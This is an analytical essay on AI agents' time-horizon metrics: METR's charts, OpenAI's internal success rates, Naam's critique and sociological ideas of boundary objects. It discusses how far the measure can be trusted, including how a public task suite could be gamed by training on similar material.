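OpenAI's data address real work more directly, because they cover research tasks that its staff needed done. OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate without human help rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions and judge whether they had succeeded. It kept only tasks where it could establish what had happened, and left out any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

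Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work, but other features of the data could make agents look worse than they are. A researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out a crucial detail, and the agent's session then counts as a failure. This can't happen with METR's tasks, because at least one person has completed each of them.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

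| Kind of task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Success rates varied less across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some tasks, such as monitoring, can be long without being hard. Watching a training run might take someone four hours, most of it spent waiting.

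OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. For example, if agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for finished models, and monitoring grew from a fifth of this work to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even though the agents had not improved. Something like this may have happened, because monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate.

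Agents can be useful to the people who work with them even if their success rate without help is low. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to team size, and the smaller team with agents would produce as much as the full team without them, then agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is weak evidence because people answer hypothetical questions loosely, but it suggests a much larger benefit than the success rates alone would.

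### Research without a known answer

OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test, run by a group based at Princeton, of whether agents could do without that help. The group asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the questions however they liked. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online.

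The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They responded to problems found in their own automated reviews by adding caveats to the existing findings. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

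Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, METR's original tasks could hardly reveal such failures, which resemble the weak results on judgment tasks in METR's November update. It is hard to assign a time horizon to an agent that abandons a promising idea on the first day, because its ability didn't run out after some number of hours.

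### Naam's case against the charts

Naam argues that the company data contradict the horizon charts on both how capable agents are and how fast they are improving. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own figures imply because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, which has published similar data for a single period, he gets nine minutes.

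Naam compares these horizons with the 80% horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of the horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points. The implied horizons are nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and a little over six hours for Google, 41 times as long. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates real horizons more than 100-fold. Naam expected some gap, because a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmers METR timed, but not one this large.

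In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam expects AI to reach superhuman performance in fields where machines can check their own answers almost perfectly, such as formal mathematics. But he objects to treating success on checkable problems as if it applied to the rest of research.

Part of the gap comes from converting index points into hours, which is unreliable for models beyond the range METR can measure. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although Mythos Preview is another company's model from earlier in the year.

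Differences that METR had already measured could explain the remaining gap. Its contractors were five to 18 times slower than maintainers, and Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times shorter when maintainers judged its work than when tests did. Multiplying these factors gives a gap of 30 to 110 times. This estimate is rough, since both factors come from small samples and OpenAI's AI judge may be more lenient than a maintainer. Even if these differences explain the gap, Naam's figure in minutes is a better guide than METR's in hours for a company that wants to know how long a task it can give an agent and get finished work back.

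The gap alone is weaker evidence against short forecasts. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam recognizes that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences. His stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is therefore widening.

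METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This is the main evidence on the other side, and it also comes from inside a company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Naam objects to Anthropic's redactions and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

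Both sides could be right about the companies they cite. A researcher who corrects an agent's work several times a day can get much more done, even if the agent rarely finishes a long task alone. Naam's criticism therefore matters less for forecasts based on uplift, such as the AI Futures Project's newer ones, than for forecasts in which AI does research without people.

### A fast and a slow reading of the same numbers

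How fast progress at OpenAI looks depends partly on the success rate used to define the time horizon. The curves drawn earlier through OpenAI's four success rates also give an 80% horizon for each month. These curves are only an illustration, and they treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
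| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's, which supports the view that growth is fast, but the 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam describes. At 50%, the gap between tests and real work is also smaller than the one he reports. If OpenAI's staff were mostly using models like GPT-6 Astra, which has a reported test horizon of 40 hours, the horizon on their tasks was 18 times shorter than on tests. Contractors' slower pace could explain that entire difference.

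The two horizons diverge because success improved more on the longer tasks. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks and 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks, so the curve became flatter. The flatter curve predicts little progress on 15-minute tasks, although neither group contains tasks that short. The 80% horizon is less than one-eighth of the task length at the nearest data point in October.

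Such a long extrapolation makes the result extremely sensitive. If October's success on the longer tasks had been three percentage points lower or higher, with everything else the same, the horizons would have been:

| October success on 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2 h 21 min | 28 minutes |
| 35% (OpenAI's estimate) | 2 h 13 min | 16 minutes |
| 38% | 2 h 1 min | 7 minutes |

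As with the invented agent earlier, the better result gives the shorter 80% horizon. A change of three points either way can put that horizon anywhere from 7 to 28 minutes, and OpenAI's AI judge could easily be wrong by that much. Errors in the estimates of human time would also flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon look too short.

The slow reading also depends on letting the curve's steepness change between the two months. Barry's tests of METR's curves favored the same steepness for all models. With a steepness of 0.58 in both months, the fit to OpenAI's data misses the four published rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. The 80% horizon then rises from seven minutes to 28, and both the 80% and 50% horizons double every three and a half months.

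The assumption of a common steepness may be wrong here. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to delegate each month, and a change in their choices could have flattened the curve. Naam's claim of slow growth may also rest on better data than these four numbers, because OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths.

Results on short tasks would distinguish the two versions. Success on half-hour tasks should have risen from about 63% in March to 73% in October if the curve really flattened, and from about 54% to 79% if its steepness stayed the same. To rule out a change in what people delegate, OpenAI would also have to rerun a fixed sample of its March tasks with its October agents.

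## Whether a shared number produces shared understanding

People who disagree about how fast AI is improving often cite the same time horizons. Naam and the AI Futures Project, for example, have both used METR's chart and reached very different timelines. A shared number could help them find out where they disagree, or it could let them talk past each other without noticing. Sociologists and historians of science have studied similar cases outside AI, but nobody appears to have applied their ideas to time horizons, so specialists haven't tested the comparisons below.

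### Cooperation without agreement

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to find out how the environment limits where species live. He depended on amateur naturalists who wanted to preserve California's wildlife and trappers who cared about the price of a skin. The university's administrators judged the museum mostly by the money and prestige it brought in.

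Star and Griesemer concluded from such cases that people can cooperate without consensus. They credit the museum's success partly to Grinnell's strict methods. Collectors had to record in a standard notebook where and when they caught each animal, which they could do without knowing any ecological theory.

The museum also relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, things that several communities use together while each gives them its own meaning. Maps of California were one example. The amateurs' maps marked campsites and trails and the biologists' maps marked ecological zones, but both showed the same outline of the state. A boundary object has to be flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognize it.

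The concept of a boundary object became so popular that people kept asking Star, its inventor, whether everything was one. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star (2010) complained that much of the later research had reduced the idea to flexible interpretation, which isn't enough because any object can mean different things to different people. In her fuller account, the groups share a loosely defined version of the object, each makes a stricter version for its own work, and people move back and forth between the two. She also thought that boundary objects arise among groups that want to work together, and that the concept isn't useful at every scale.

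In *Trading Zone*, Galison uses anthropologists' work on trade to explain how physicists cooperate. Two peoples can agree on the rules of an exchange even if they attach completely different significance to the goods, or to the exchange itself. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals and conferences, and may use words like "mass" and "energy" differently, yet they coordinate on particular problems. Groups that trade often develop a contact language, which can be a small jargon, a pidgin or eventually a full creole. Galison argues that disunity makes science strong and stable.

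### Time horizons as a boundary object

Time horizons have the loose common core that Star describes. Almost anyone can understand the idea that AI now does tasks that take a person a certain number of hours, and the idea is vague enough to suit every group as long as nobody specifies a success rate or a task suite.

Most of the specialists also have a stricter version of the loose idea of a time horizon. METR fits a curve to results on its own tasks. The AI Futures Project made an 80% horizon of one year a milestone. Mertens and colleagues measured success against task length in written office work, and AISI did the same for hacking under a fixed token limit. The US Council of Economic Advisers, however, listed task length as a metric to track without giving a success rate, so it treats the loose idea as if it were already a measurement.

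Specialists often move between the versions. Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis on METR's data to find out why their curve was flatter. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software results to compare with its own. Cunningham works on the economics of automated research and also raised the problem of biased human times at METR. Kwa, an evaluator, simplified the forecasters' model and made a forecast of his own.

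The White House documents show no such exchange, since the April 2026 document repeated the old trend after METR had re-estimated it. Under Star's conditions, the horizon is a boundary object for the specialists, including those at AISI, but only a popular statistic for many people who quote it. Investors who study each new point on the chart, for example, aren't trying to work with METR.

The specialists might have understood one another without the time horizon. METR and the AI Futures Project have offices in the same building, and many of the people involved read the same forums. Cooperation between groups that already share most of their background is weak evidence that the horizon made it possible. AISI and the economists at MIT provide better evidence, because they adapted the method to quite different work.

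METR's published data may have done more for mutual understanding than its chart. Star and Griesemer's four kinds of boundary object include repositories, such as libraries, from which people can take what they need without first agreeing on a purpose. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to test its assumptions, and so did ErnestScribbler. They could do this without settling what an eight-hour horizon means for jobs or AI research, and both analyses gave people with opposing views something specific to argue about.

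### What an eight-hour horizon supports

Suppose METR reports a 50% horizon of eight hours for a new agent. The table shows what each group could reasonably conclude and what it would still have to find out. The forecaster's and policymaker's figures are illustrative and assume the horizon keeps doubling every four or seven months.

| Reader | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
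| Evaluator | The agent should succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a contractor eight hours. It is three doublings ahead of an agent with a one-hour horizon on the same suite. | Whether it has specific dangerous abilities, and how well it does other kinds of work |
| Forecaster | A horizon of one work-month is 4.4 doublings away, which takes about 18 months at the faster pace and 31 at the slower one. | Which horizon an automated coder needs, and whether the doubling time will change |
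| Economist | Delegating an eight-hour task of this kind saves money if running the agent and checking its work cost less than four hours of a worker's pay, and the check catches every failure. | What missed errors cost, and how much of a job such tasks take up |
| Policymaker | If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, the best horizon by then would be about 86 hours at the slower pace and 512 at the faster one. | What harm or job losses to expect at those horizons |

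The four conclusions are compatible, but using one group's conclusion to answer another group's question can lead to mistakes. An official who treats the forecaster's 18 months as the time until companies stop hiring programmers has skipped the economist's calculation. The cost of checking the AI's work could by itself change the answer by years.

"Eight hours" is also ambiguous unless the success rate is stated. METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate, while AISI and the International AI Safety Report use 80%. With a steepness of 0.6, an agent with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. Two officials could therefore agree that AI has an eight-hour horizon while thinking of agents more than two doublings apart, which is about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months.

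### What the common unit leaves out

Sociologists use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric, which means ignoring whatever the metric doesn't cover. Measuring tasks in hours of human work let METR put GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one chart. But on this measure, four hours of watching a training run count the same as four hours of writing difficult code.

Several organizations have now measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 in hours or minutes of human work:

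| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the Claude app, judged by Claude | 50% | about 19 hours |
| Requests from companies' software, judged by Claude | 50% | 3.5 hours |
| METR's task suite | 50% | about 2 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, scored by tests | 50% | 50 minutes |
| AISI's hacking tasks | 80% | 16 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified, judged by maintainers | 50% | 8 minutes |

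The longest of the six time horizons is more than 140 times the shortest, though all six describe the same model. At four months per doubling, that gap equals more than two years of progress. All six could be correct, because they differ in the kind of work, the judge, the success rate and how much help the model got from people. The unit doesn't show these differences. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found large gaps between kinds of work when the method stayed the same.

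Time horizons may also add little information beyond a model's ordinary benchmark score, as *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, suggests. The mathematics partly supports this. If every agent's success curve has the same steepness, which tests by Barry and by Nguyen and Fithian favored, an agent's average score on a fixed suite determines its horizon, and a higher score always means a longer horizon. Expressing the score in hours then mainly helps people picture it, so the unit's usefulness depends a good deal on whether they picture the right thing.

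Star found a similar loss of detail in her research on 19th-century medicine. English doctors gave the families of epileptic patients printed forms for recording seizures. The families also wrote notes in the margins, for instance that the patient had eaten too much hot soup the day before or had been out in the night air. The doctors dismissed these notes, which didn't fit the form, and they were lost in the files.

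People who copy METR's numbers also often drop its qualifications, as in Epoch AI's mistaken "longest task" description. A wiki entry, businessdatasolutions' *METR*, describes task horizons as the time over which AI models can successfully complete tasks, which again makes them sound like a measure of endurance. The entry does keep one important qualification, that METR and Anthropic calculated their figures for Sonnet 4.5 differently.

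### Coordination and hidden disagreement

The best evidence that time horizons help people coordinate is that groups with different aims have copied the design. Anthropic's economists used their usage data to plot success against how long tasks take people, and OpenAI now reports its agents' success by hours of human work. Without this shared design, nobody could even roughly compare growth on METR's tests with growth in OpenAI's own research.

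In forecasting, people can share results without agreeing on what they mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to predict METR's 80% horizon. Panelists may disagree about whether a long horizon means that AI research is nearly automated or means very little, yet each can commit to a number and find out later who was closer. This is better than arguing about when AI will become "generally intelligent", because people can keep disputing what that term means.

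But a panelist can predict the horizon correctly and still be wrong about what follows from it. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that forecasts of AI timelines have been much better at attracting discussion than at reducing ignorance. It points out that the horizon was the main input to *AI 2027*'s timelines forecast, which reached millions of people, including the US vice president. Its author worries that this spread confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. One commenter on the essay thought the benchmark is relevant to automating AI research, but also wanted to know when AI could invent new science or take over the world, and agreeing on the horizon doesn't answer those questions.

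Wide attention also makes the weaknesses of a small sample matter more. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose an agent succeeds on seven of the 14 tasks and then learns to do two more. Its horizon would nearly double if METR fitted a curve with a steepness of 0.6 to those tasks alone. The real effect would be smaller because METR fits the whole suite, but a reader of the chart couldn't distinguish it from broad progress. The post nevertheless calls the plot an excellent idea and mainly criticizes what people infer from it.

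Repeated corrections haven't stopped people from misreading the time horizon as a measure of endurance. The New York Times introduced it that way in April 2026, after corrections by Second Thoughts and Kwa. Galison's idea of contact languages offers a plausible explanation. People who hear an unfamiliar technical term know to ask for a translation, but "hours" sounds like ordinary English, so readers think they have understood it.

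Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argues that creating a boundary object always expresses some dominance by one group, according to doc.surf's *Boundary object*. This is also a concern with time horizons, because METR decides which tasks represent human work, whom to time and which models to test. It chose mainly software tasks, partly because it worries about automated AI research. An economist most interested in nursing or sales would have built a different suite.

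Star and Griesemer warn that a shared method is sure to fail if it simply imposes one group's vision on the others. METR's influence doesn't go that far, because nobody has to use its numbers, and AISI and Anthropic have made their own. But AISI and Anthropic use different tasks, so their results don't extend METR's trend line. The forecasting panels also depend on METR to publish the values that settle their predictions. If METR is too busy to test a model, or can't measure it, most other groups have no new data point to discuss.

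On balance, the horizon has helped people who go back to the data or build their own version to find out fairly precisely where they disagree, for instance about the steepness of the curve or the horizon an automated coder would need. People who see only the headline number probably learn that AI is improving fast, which is true, but the number doesn't help them much in deciding what to expect.

### When the shared measure reaches its limit

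Boundary objects may not last. In a passage quoted by Moore, Star observes that administrators and regulators often try to make the loose and strict versions of an object equivalent. A law that required safeguards for models with time horizons above 40 hours would do this by treating METR's rough estimate as a legal fact.

So far, the best models have put more pressure on the measure than regulators have. They became too capable for TH1.1 to measure well, so METR estimated the lengths of much longer tasks for TH2 and kept hours as the unit. Outsiders still see hours, but those hours are less closely tied to timed human work than before. Longer tasks are also harder to picture. METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long projects involve other people, so it isn't obvious what a month of work by one person should look like.

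Specialists now rely more on composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index can combine many benchmarks, so it stays useful after models max out one of them, but hardly anyone can picture what a point represents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Naam's rate of about five points per doubling, this would turn 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon into roughly nine hours. METR had already given Opus 4.6, an older model, a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimates are too uncertain for these figures to contradict each other, but converting points into hours to make them understandable brings back the uncertainty that the index was meant to avoid.

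The result that spread from METR's report on Anthropic was that AI progress there was going about twice as fast. Figures like this may replace hours in public discussion. "Twice as fast" is even easier to grasp than an eight-hour horizon, and just as easy to misread. Readers could take it to mean index points per year, a researcher's output or the rate at which horizons double. METR meant the overall pace of progress on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's redactions also make this number much harder for outsiders to check than a horizon.

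The groups will most likely end up using different measures, with specialists adopting newer ones while officials and journalists keep quoting the old trend because they understand it, or think they do. This has begun to happen, as when the White House used the old doubling time. If new laws depend on such figures, an outdated trend could do more damage than a noisy one.

Examples could help the groups interpret a score in the same way. Cotra learned more from the list of long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved than from its fitted horizon, and a layperson can read such a list too. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat", and a score without examples has much the same problem. Evaluators could publish a few tasks at each level of an index, with how long each took people and how often agents succeeded. But developers could then train on those tasks,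 so METR would have to retire them from its suite and pay for new ones.
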